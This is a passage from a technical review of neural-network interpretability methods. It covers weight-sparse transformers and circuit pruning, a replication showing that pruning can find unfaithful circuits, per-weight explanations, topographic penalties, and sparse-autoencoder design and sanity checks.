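Like an L0 penalty on activity, a limit on the number of weights favours particular axes. To read a feature from the residual stream, a neuron needs one connection for each channel the feature is spread over, so the limit favours keeping each concept in a single channel.

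The models also had a mild limit on activations, with about one in four allowed to be nonzero. A moderate limit improved the balance between performance and readability, while a strict one made it worse. Sparser weights also made residual stream activations sparser without any further constraint.

### Pruning to a circuit

To test whether these networks were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable contains a string or a set.

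They then searched for the smallest part of the network that could do each task. They divided the network into nodes, such as single neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream, and counted each nonzero weight between two nodes as an edge. They gave each node an on-off gate, where switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data. An optimiser adjusted the gates to lower the task loss plus an L0 penalty on the number of nodes left on. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

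The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. When Gao and colleagues switched off only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the task fell severely.

Part of the 16-fold difference probably comes from counting edges rather than neurons. If ten nodes can each read from ten others, a dense network has 100 edges between them, while a sparse one might have only ten. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to trace, but the result doesn't mean that 16 times fewer neurons take part.

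### How one circuit closes a string

The clearest example is the circuit for closing a string. In Python, a string must end with the same kind of quote that opened it, single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it uses an attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then copies information, called the value, mostly from the tokens whose keys match best.

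1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the opening quote. One is positive for both kinds of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key. The query is always positive, so the head copies from the token that contains the opening quote.
3. The head uses the second neuron's output as its value, so it copies the type of quote to the end of the string. A positive value raises the probability of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

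The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. Only some of its nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detections over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens, but only 0.01 among 200. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Correctly predicting a mistake by the whole, unpruned network is stronger evidence for the explanation than a small circuit alone. Long nested lists also caused dense models of similar ability to fail.

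Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits in this detail, chosen because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. The third, which tracks a variable's type, was only partly readable.

### Capability, size and cost

In a network of fixed size, removing more weights shrank the circuits but raised the loss on code prediction. Widening the network while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed reduced both circuit size and loss, because the wider network has more ways to arrange its connections and fewer of them per neuron. Training on more data usually lowered the loss but made the circuits larger.

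The sparsest weights didn't give the best results on every measure of readability. Gao and colleagues also tested whether they could replace each node's activation with one of just two values, so that a person would only need to know when the node was on. At a fixed network size, the replacement generally worked better with more nonzero weights, although the results were noisy. Some nodes that failed this test were still understandable. One in the bracket circuit has three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

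The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and on Nvidia's H100 the circuits that do this are about 16 times as fast as the general-purpose ones that could skip scattered zeros. Training also produces many dead neurons. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they don't expect the method to produce models that compete with the most capable ones.

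They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two to have matching computations, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quote from "double" to "single" and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit, for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

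This evidence gives some support to the weakest version of the claim about regularisers, because the dense model also seems to represent the type of quote. But it covers only two features, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

In February 2026, a researcher replicated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. Turner and colleagues cite this work as a warning that small, readable circuits can misrepresent what a network computes.

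The replication mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. It counted nodes instead of edges, so the choice to count edges can't explain the whole difference. On two tasks that involve choosing a pronoun, the sparse models needed fewer nodes than the dense one. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models needed fewer, and by a smaller margin.

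The researcher then tested the pruning method on a nonsensical task. In the original task, the model had to continue a phrase such as "when Rita smiled," with "she", or with "he" if the name was male. In the altered task, the right answer was "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. The network had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit that followed it with more than 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task. Choosing which nodes to keep is a kind of training, and with thousands to choose from, it can create a behaviour that the full network doesn't have.

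A node could also have a different role in a pruned circuit than in the full network. In one pruned circuit, a node's activation was negative on questions and close to zero elsewhere, and the circuit used it to help set the probability of a question mark. In the full network, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence didn't show whether the sentence was a question.

The most telling failure involved prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the correct pronoun depends on the first name. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. This shortcut fails on a prompt with Leo and Peter, where it gives "her". The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun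 a probability near zero when the names had the same gender. The full network was right on 81% of these prompts, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut.

One likely cause is the normalisation step near the output, which rescales activations to a standard size. Deleting nodes shrinks the activations, so the step magnifies the rest, and a few nodes can have as much effect as many did before. Holding the scale at its original value produced larger circuits. This change improved performance on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in another, so it doesn't fully solve the problem.

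The replication also differed from the original by setting deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average, because this gave smaller circuits. The researcher later acknowledged that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Gao and colleagues had already warned that their circuits don't pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. One such test replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's activation with values from other inputs instead of its average.

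As the researcher pointed out, these results are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. They still weaken the evidence from circuit size, because nobody has yet shown that the 16-fold difference would remain with a more faithful pruning method.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Another approach removes a single weight and leaves the rest of the network intact, instead of pruning the network. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used this approach in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* to test whether a short rule could describe when a weight matters on text like the model's whole training data, not just on one task.

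They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read these passages and wrote 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as one that is true whenever the current token is "import" or "from". They then scored each rule in two ways. Recovery is the share of the weight's effect on the loss that returns when they restore the weight only where the rule is true. Inverse is the share that returns when they restore it only where the rule is false. The overall score is

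score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.001. If restoring it on tokens where the rule is true lowers the loss by 0.0009, and restoring it on all other tokens lowers the loss by 0.0001, then recovery is 0.9, inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens. Without the second condition, a rule could pass by being true for nearly all tokens.

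The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column applies the strictest test, because the rule has to work reliably across ten new samples of text. The two story models come from the replication and share an architecture. Pythia-70m is a small, ordinary language model.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
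| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

A conference abstract on the experiment, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the column for one new sample. The stricter test lowers all the rates but makes the relative gap much larger. The full paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any column.

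The two story models offer the best comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Only about 2% of the sparse model's weights are nonzero, or about 20 in every 1,000, and 18 of those 20 lack a reliable rule. In the dense model, about 985 in every 1,000 weights lack one. Sparse training leaves far fewer weights to explain, and a larger share of them have simple explanations.

Part of the gap may come from how easy the effects are to measure. Removing one weight from a dense model usually changes the loss very little, and noise can hide such a small change. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that interpretable weights were most common among weights with large effects, and the dense models had few of these. The rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

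Most of the rules refer to a single token, and few use tokens more than two or three positions away. In the code model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero incoming weights. Different weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits, a distinction missing from the label "detects digits". Another weight, in the string-closing circuit, makes the model less likely to close a string too early. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quote mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Including up to eight earlier tokens in the rule raised the score to 0.83.

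The method may miss weights whose role depends on meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, because a short Python function can't easily express such conditions. It also explains only when a weight matters, while a complete explanation of the string-closing circuit would also need to cover what each weight does.

### Penalties that make neighbours alike

Other regularisers leave the connections in place and are meant to arrange the neurons more clearly. In many parts of the brain, cells that are close together respond to similar things. An ordinary hidden layer has no such order, since swapping two neurons along with their connections does not change the layer's function. Several penalties create this order by discouraging differences between neurons that are neighbours on a grid.

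An early version is graph spectral regularisation, from Tong, van Dijk and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Neuron Structuring with Graph Spectral Regularization*. It adds the penalty

Σ Aᵢⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ)²

where the sum runs over pairs of neurons, zᵢ is a neuron's activation, and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between two neurons on the grid. Tong and colleagues applied it to an 8 × 8 grid of neurons in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Images of the same digit came to activate the same region of the grid. A 9 that the network mistook for a 7 strongly activated the region for 7, so a person could see the mistake on the map. The penalty affected accuracy about as much as L1 and L2 penalties did.

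TopoLoss, which Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, introduced, acts on weights instead of activations. It arranges a layer's units on a grid and, for each input, makes a map of the weights from that input to every unit. It then blurs the map by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again. The penalty is

−(1/N) Σᵢ cos(Cᵢ, C′ᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the map for input i, C′ᵢ is its blurred copy, and N is the number of maps. The cosine is highest when blurring changes the map least, which means that neighbouring units have similar weights.

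Deb and colleagues trained image classifiers and small language models with this penalty. The language models did about as well as ordinary ones on a grammar test, but the strongest penalty reduced the accuracy of one image classifier by 25%. Models with smoother maps had activations that varied along fewer independent directions. This would happen if neighbouring units duplicated each other, and it doesn't show that any unit is easier to understand.

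Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested interpretability directly. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-100 with a penalty that they also call TopoLoss, though its formula is different:

α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

Here wᵢ and wⱼ are the weight vectors of neighbouring units, and α is the strength of the penalty. Unlike the cosine version, this penalty also falls when all the weights shrink.

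Penalising differences between neighbouring units' weights need not make neurons monosemantic, as a small example suggests. Suppose four units sit in a row, and each cat detector has weights (1, 0) and each car detector has weights (0, 1). The order cat, cat, car, car has one boundary between unlike neighbours and a penalty of 2α, while cat, car, cat, car has three boundaries and a penalty of 6α. In the grouped order, replacing the cat detectors with units that have weights (0.71, 0.71) and the car detectors with units that have weights (0.71, −0.71) leaves the penalty at 2α, even though every unit now responds to both cats and cars. The penalty therefore favours placing similar units together, but it doesn't favour pure units over mixed ones.

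The results fit this reasoning. Ranka and colleagues trained three networks at each strength and measured selectivity on a scale from 0, for a neuron equally active for all classes, to 1, for a neuron active for only one. To measure causal concentration, they found the 16 neurons most active for a class and copied their activations from an image of that class into the network's processing of another image. They then divided the resulting change in the output by the change from copying 16 random neurons.

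| Penalty strength α | Causal concentration | Neuron selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 0.234 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 0.235 | 61.4% |
| 1 | 2.79 | 0.236 | 59.6% |

The strongest penalty made the most active neurons more influential relative to random ones, but it left selectivity almost unchanged and reduced accuracy by 1.6 points. Ranka and colleagues conclude that the penalty organises circuits without separating the concepts inside each neuron.

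The evidence for local circuits is weaker than it appears from the causal ratios. Ranka and colleagues chose the groups of 16 neurons they call "topographic clusters" by activity, not by position. With the strongest penalty, these neurons were only slightly closer together on the grid than neurons chosen at random, with an average distance of 9.9 units compared with 10.6. The increase in causal concentration is highly significant if all 60 combinations of class and network count as independent, but they come from only three networks, with 20 from each. A test on the three network averages gave p = 0.08.

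Ranka and colleagues also report that an SAE needed 11% fewer active units to represent the networks with the strongest penalty, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. However, differences in accuracy account for 72% of the variation in the number of active units across the nine networks. The count is also puzzling because the paper describes an SAE that keeps 32 units active but reports more than 1,100 active units per token.

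The flat selectivity scores have the same limitation as the class selectivity index, because a neuron that had come to detect only fur or only wheels would still get a low score.

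## Sparsity penalties in dictionaries fitted after training

Researchers fit a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the activations of an already trained network, so the sparsity penalty affects only the SAE. If the SAE's units are interpretable, their meaning could come from the network, the penalty or the text that produced the activations.

### The objective and its shrinkage

For an activation vector x, an SAE computes

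z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder weights W_enc determine when each unit is active. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one unit adds to the reconstruction x̂, and the columns together form a dictionary. The original version minimises the average over inputs of

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

Because the activations can't be negative, the second term is an L1 penalty. This is the sparse coding that Olshausen and Field applied to photographs, with an added encoder that calculates the activations in one step. Most SAEs also fix the length of each column at 1, for the same reason that Olshausen and Field controlled the size of their patterns.

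Suppose a feature is present with strength 1.0 and λ is 0.2. If the matching unit has activation z, the loss is ½(1 − z)² + 0.2z. This is lowest at z = 0.8, where it equals 0.18, compared with 0.2 at z = 1, so the SAE reconstructs the feature as 0.8. The penalty subtracts the same 0.2 from every feature, as L1 does with weights, so a feature with strength 0.15 is reconstructed as zero. Many papers leave out the ½, which halves the shrinkage for the same λ.

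A second drawback of the L1 penalty, according to *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026), is that it produces dead units, which never activate.

### How TopK and JumpReLU avoid shrinkage

A TopK SAE limits the number of active units directly and minimises only the reconstruction error. No penalty shrinks the remaining activations, so the SAE reconstructs a feature of strength 1.0 as 1.0. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, which lets a complicated input use more units than a simple one.

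JumpReLU gives each unit a learned threshold θ. Values above θ pass through unchanged and the rest become zero. With θ = 0.3, a value of 1.0 stays at 1.0 and a value of 0.15 becomes 0. An ordinary ReLU could remove the 0.15 by subtracting 0.3 first, but the 1.0 would then become 0.7. JumpReLU training uses an L0 penalty, which counts the active units, and approximates its slope near the threshold.

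These methods correct the size of the activations, but they still favour using one unit over two, which can distort what the units mean.

### Feature absorption

Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" and "snake" by perpendicular directions s and n, each of length 1. The activation vector for the word "snake" is then s + n. A dictionary with one unit for each feature must activate both units on this word, for a total activation of 2.

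Another dictionary gives the snake unit the direction (s + n)/√2. This unit alone can rebuild the whole vector for "snake" with an activation of 1.41. The "starts with S" unit stays off for "snake" but still responds to "sun" and "sand". Both dictionaries rebuild every word perfectly, but the second has a lower L1 penalty and a lower L0 count. Under a TopK rule, it also leaves a place free for another feature.

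Chanin and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in 2024. A person who read the passages that activate the general unit would call it a detector for words that start with S. That description would be right for most such words but wrong for "snake", and nothing in those passages would reveal the exception. A wider dictionary has room for more units like the one for "snake", and each can stop the general unit from activating on another word.

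The energy penalty had a similar effect when it favoured a neuron for "animal other than a dog". That neuron was easy to name, unlike a unit for "starts with S, except for snake and forty other words".

### Too few active units or too many

Absorption can happen even at the right sparsity level, and a wrong level causes other errors. Suppose a and b are perpendicular features of length 1, and K = 1, so only one unit can be active. When an input contains both features, a dictionary with one unit for each can reconstruct only one of them. A single unit in the direction (a + b)/√2 can reconstruct both, so a dictionary trained with too low a limit tends to merge features that occur together.

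If the limit K on active units is too high, the reconstruction error may not determine the dictionary. Suppose each input contains only a or only b, but K = 2. Separate units for a and b reconstruct the inputs perfectly, and so do three mixed units with the directions (a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. The first two, each with an activation of 0.71, add up to a, and the first and third add up to b. Training a TopK SAE therefore does not favour the separate units, but an L1 penalty does, just as it favours the unrotated code for cats and cars.

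With an L1 penalty, λ sets the sparsity level indirectly. Heap and colleagues fitted SAEs with different values of λ to artificial activations they had built from known features. SAEs with enough units recovered the features almost perfectly when λ was in a middle range, which Heap and colleagues call a "Goldilocks zone". In a real network, nobody knows how many features are active at once, so nobody can check whether λ or K is in the right range.

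### Co-occurrence and mixed units

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, trace mixed units to how often concepts occur together. They describe a dictionary by three numbers:

- The rate is the average number of active units.
- The distortion is the average squared reconstruction error.
- The polysemanticity is the average over units of 1 − c², where c is the unit's closest cosine similarity to any true concept.

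A unit that lies along one concept has a polysemanticity of 0, and the snake unit that absorbed "starts with S" has 0.5.

Their theory assumes that concepts are perpendicular and either present or absent, and that every unit writes a sum of whole concepts. In a dictionary of pure units, each active unit then removes exactly 1 from the squared error, so

distortion + rate = average number of concepts present

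If inputs contain three concepts on average, a pure dictionary with two active units has an average error of 1. A unit that writes two concepts at once can reduce the error by 2 while counting as only one active unit.

An SAE might have two units for three concepts, "fork", "knife" and "dog", each present in 10% of inputs. Forks and knives occur together in 8% of inputs. Two pure units, which each reconstruct a single concept, leave out the third, so the average error is 0.10. If one unit instead reconstructs "fork and knife" and the other "dog", errors occur only on inputs with a fork or a knife alone, so the average error is 0.04. In general, replacing a pure "knife" unit with the joint one lowers the error if more than half of the inputs with a knife also contain a fork.

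This condition depends on how often the concepts occur together, not on their correlation. If all three concepts were independent and each appeared in 80% of inputs, their correlations would be zero, but a joint unit would still lower the error from 0.80 to 0.32.

A third unit would remove the advantage of merging forks and knives. The example is still relevant to real SAEs, which have many thousands of units, because the limit on active units applies at any width. That limit favours absorption in the "snake" example. Mencattini and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions and added a penalty on polysemanticity. Purer dictionaries had more active units or larger errors, as the theory predicts.

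They conclude that reducing polysemanticity without such a sacrifice requires different training data, not a better architecture or optimiser. This follows within their model, but they acknowledge that its assumptions are too simple to describe real SAEs exactly.

Their use of the theory to check interpretability measures is less convincing. They compared pairs of SAEs in which one was at least as sparse and as accurate as the other. They argue that a valid measure should never rate the sparser, more accurate SAE as less polysemantic. For TopK SAEs on Google's Gemma language models, AutoInterp scores broke this rule in 89% of pairs, compared with 50% for a random measure. But the theory concerns the purest possible dictionary at each level of sparsity and error, and ordinary training does not search for it, so the SAEs that scored better on AutoInterp may have been easier to interpret.

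### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka SAEs use a training objective that discourages absorption. It adds up the reconstruction errors of several groups of units, each working without the units outside it. The first group is small, and each later group includes the one before it, up to the whole dictionary.

Suppose the "starts with S" unit is in the smallest group and the snake unit is not. If the "starts with S" unit is off for "snake", the smallest group reconstructs none of the vector s + n, and its squared error is 2. If the unit is on, only n is missing and the error is 1. The extra term therefore favours keeping the "starts with S" unit active for every word that starts with S, so the snake unit only has to add n.

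Bussmann and colleagues, who introduced Matryoshka training in 2025, reported less absorption and cleaner separation of concepts, with slightly worse reconstruction. However, the small groups are themselves narrow dictionaries, in which merging concepts that often occur together, such as fork and knife, lowers the error. Matryoshka training may therefore protect general units from absorption while making some of them mix such concepts.

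### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE found the features that a network uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed for the starting weights. With 131,000 units trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed across seeds more often than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. One possible reason is that the L1 penalty can differ between dictionaries that score equally under a TopK rule, as in the example with three mixed units.

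Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to make the solution less arbitrary by penalising the SAE's own weights. They added

λ_w (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

or the equivalent L1 penalty to the loss. In their main experiments the decoder columns had a fixed length, so the L2 penalty in effect acted only on the encoder.

A feature counted as shared between two runs if its encoder weights and its decoder weights both had a close match in the other run. On images of handwritten digits, 1.7% of live units were shared without a weight penalty, 14.1% with L1 and 22.5% with L2. When dead units were included, L1 was ahead, with 14.1% shared, compared with 12.5% for L2.

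The increase was larger for TopK SAEs trained on the language model Pythia-70M, where L2 raised the share from under 2% to about 35% of live units. But L2 also left about 90% of the units dead. With K = 40, the ordinary SAE had 16,384 live units and the penalised one had 1,699. At these sizes, 2% is about 330 features and 35% is about 590, so the number of shared features grew much less than the percentage did.

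Jedryszek and Crook then tested whether the features could steer the model. They added a unit's decoder direction to the model's activations during text generation and used a second language model to assess whether the text had moved towards the concept in the unit's description. With L2, the success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%.

This comparison leaves out 115 of the 300 units sampled from the penalised SAE, because the test covered only units with a valid description. All 300 units sampled from the ordinary SAE had one. If the 115 omitted units all counted as failures, the penalised SAE's rate would be 8.0%. The average AutoInterp score was about the same with the penalty as without it. The correlation between a unit's score and its ability to steer the model rose from 0.06 but was still weak, at 0.14.

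Jedryszek and Crook attribute the improvement in steering mainly to the removal of weak or redundant units. At K = 40, the directions of the surviving units overlapped about as much as those in the ordinary SAE. They suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 units would learn similar features, but they did not train one, so the improvement may be due more to dictionary size than to weight penalties.

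### Two extra penalties for TopK

A TopK rule limits how many units are active but does not penalise the responses of units that narrowly miss selection. A unit for dogs might also respond moderately to wolves, foxes and rugs. The rule discards those responses when K other units respond more strongly, but could keep them when fewer do.

Jacquier and colleagues tested two ways of sharpening these responses. The first is an L1 penalty on only the activations that TopK is about to discard, so it doesn't shrink the ones TopK keeps. When they penalised the kept activations too, reconstruction worsened much faster as the penalty grew.

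The second penalises the ratio

Σᵢ aᵢ / √(Σᵢ aᵢ²)

where aᵢ are the activations before selection. The square of this ratio acts as a count of effective units. It is 4 for four equal activations and 1 for a single one. Activations of 3 and 4 give (7/5)², or 1.96. Doubling all the activations leaves the ratio unchanged, so the penalty favours concentrating activity without favouring smaller values.

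Both penalties applied only to units that TopK had selected at least once in the current batch. The other units get no gradient from the reconstruction error, so a penalty could only push them further towards zero. In one test with 8,192 units, removing this restriction raised the number of dead units under the first penalty from 40 to 2,514.

The SAEs take the outputs of three image networks as input. The monosemanticity score is the average similarity between the images that activate a unit, with more weight on images that activate it more strongly. The table gives results averaged over three seeds for K = 64 on Open Images, a large collection of photographs.

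| Image network | TopK alone | With L1 on discarded activations | With ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.386, 2 dead | 0.424, 1 dead | 0.401, 10 dead |
| SigLIP2 | 0.519, 140 dead | 0.545, 83 dead | 0.522, 254 dead |
| Supervised ViT | 0.129, 0 dead | 0.217, 0 dead | 0.195, 1 dead |

Both penalties raised the score without harming reconstruction. The first penalty had the larger effect and tended to reduce the number of dead units, while the ratio penalty tended to increase it. The pattern was similar for other values of K and on ImageNet, although the ratio penalty made almost no difference for SigLIP2. A measure based on human labels gave the same ranking. For the supervised network at K = 32, an average of 24% of the images that activated a unit came from its main class with TopK alone, compared with 38% with the first penalty and 31% with the ratio penalty.

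The penalties also made the SAEs less dependent on the exact value of K. When Jacquier and colleagues kept more than K units after training, the ordinary SAE's reconstructions got worse, but those of the penalised SAEs barely changed. With the ratio penalty, reconstruction also degraded less when they kept fewer than K.

Scores in different rows of the table are not comparable. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, point out that the score depends on the network used to measure the similarity between images. CLIP gives even unrelated images fairly similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.52, compared with 0.07 for another network, DINOv3. This raises the scores of all units measured with CLIP, whatever they respond to. Comparisons within a row are safer because each row uses a single network.

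### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Better scores don't show that the features come from the network itself. As the first section explained, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs often get similar fuzzing scores on trained language models and on models with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so the sparsity rule might create the appearance of meaning by itself.

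A control experiment by Heap and colleagues shows that a sparsity rule can't make readable units out of just any data. They gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so a word no longer had a consistent input. When they used the same kind of TopK SAE, with 32 active units, its scores fell close to chance.

The readable units of random networks probably come from the text. Most words and topics are absent from most passages, so the input is already sparse. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists the few features that are present and D holds the feature directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the sparse list z, so an SAE can still find it. ReLUs complicate this argument, but in small experiments, random networks with ReLUs seemed to preserve or even increase the sparsity of their inputs. Heap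 and colleagues leave open which of these two effects explains the results for language models.

Trained networks still differ from random ones in the more abstract units of their later layers. Earlier work by Bricken and colleagues also found a clear difference in the scores between trained and random one-layer transformers.

### Random dictionaries

Another test keeps the trained network but prevents the SAE from learning properly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 units on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three handicapped versions:

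- The frozen decoder keeps every unit's direction at its random starting value.
- The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine what activates each unit, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at 0.8 or higher.

The soft-frozen version did almost as well as full training. With about 160 active units, it explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained JumpReLU SAE. With BatchTopK, the soft-frozen SAE had an AutoInterp score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. It also did as well as full training at causal editing, where researchers replace some of the SAE activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". An edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French.

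Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

However, the soft-frozen SAE could still have learned a good deal about the network's features. A dictionary direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn until its cosine similarity to that feature is 0.6 while keeping a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction. The SAE's encoder can also learn freely.

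Fully freezing the decoder tests the effect of training more cleanly, and training clearly helped. With the decoder frozen, the JumpReLU version explained only 58% of the variance. The BatchTopK version scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 after full training. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of units had AutoInterp scores above 0.7.

Sparse probing results hardly depended on learned directions. In this test, researchers pick the single unit that best separates texts with a given property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. Among tens of thousands of units, a few will match almost any property by chance. With about 225 active units, the frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE both reached 70% accuracy.

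### Recovering features that researchers already know

The most direct test is to fit an SAE to activations whose features are known. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and added about 20 of them together to make each input. They gave every SAE 3,200 units and a target of 20 active ones, which matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some unit had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it.

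When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on how many features can be active for each input, which makes it harder for training to find alternative codes.

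In a more realistic version of the test, the most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. TopK's recovery fell to 43% of the features, and the other three SAEs recovered 7 to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance. The SAEs found mostly the most common features, because missing a rare one adds little to the average error. Matryoshka training recovered slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones. Because the features were independent, none implied another in the way that "snake" implies "starts with S", so the test could not show whether Matryoshka training prevents absorption.

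The Sparse Transformer allows a similar test on real text, because each MLP's output is a sum of at most eight known vectors. Korznikov and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on the output of the middle layer. The SAE had as many units as the layer has neurons, with at most eight active at a time, so the true vectors were one possible dictionary for it.

They also trained a transcoder, which has the same structure as an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. For each neuron's output vector, they found the most similar direction in each dictionary and averaged the cosine similarities.

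| Method | Similarity to the true vectors | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.465 | 0.038 |
| Transcoder | 0.709 | 0.010 |

If the directions were random and evenly spread, the similarity would be about 0.24. The SAE found part of the true structure but was far from recovering it, even though its reconstruction error was low. This result is much worse than TopK's near-perfect recovery of artificial features that were all equally common. Real features differ in frequency and often occur together, which may explain some of the gap.

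The test also measures the harm from a wrong sparsity level. When Korznikov and colleagues lowered the limit on active units from eight to four, the SAE's similarity to the true vectors fell to 0.378, while the transcoder's fell only to 0.661.

The transcoder's structure matches that of the layer it copies, but its advantage does not depend on an exact match. It also did better with four or 16 active units, and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka training, where the match is no longer exact. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can use any directions that add up to the right output, while a transcoder's units must also respond to the right inputs. In this test, which covers a single layer of a small model, both methods used the same sparsity rule, so the transcoder's better recovery came from its training task rather than a better penalty.

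## Meaningful features without a penalty aimed at meaning

In whole networks too, the training task may matter more than the penalty. On this opposing view, the data, task and architecture already produce meaningful features, and a special regulariser adds little.

Several earlier results fit this idea. Sparse coding learned edge features only because photographs contain edges, and SAEs produced readable units even from random networks, probably because text is already sparse. Individual neurons in the early layers of image networks detect curves, although nobody added a penalty for this. Elhage and colleagues point out that similar neurons appear in many networks, which would be surprising if a network's features were mostly accidents of its training.

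### A small autoencoder with no penalty

The simplest evidence for this view comes from the toy networks in which Elhage and colleagues studied superposition. Each input is a list of n features. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list x into m numbers, h = Wx, and reconstructs it as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the average over inputs of

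Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. This loss contains no penalty on activity or weights. Sparsity here is a property of the data, so S = 0.9 means that each feature is absent from 90% of inputs.

Without the ReLU, the best network represents only the m most important features, in perpendicular directions, however sparse the inputs are. With the ReLU, the network can represent more features when the inputs are sparse. Given five features of varying importance and two dimensions, it represented only the two most important when the inputs were dense. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, as the pentagon described in the first section.

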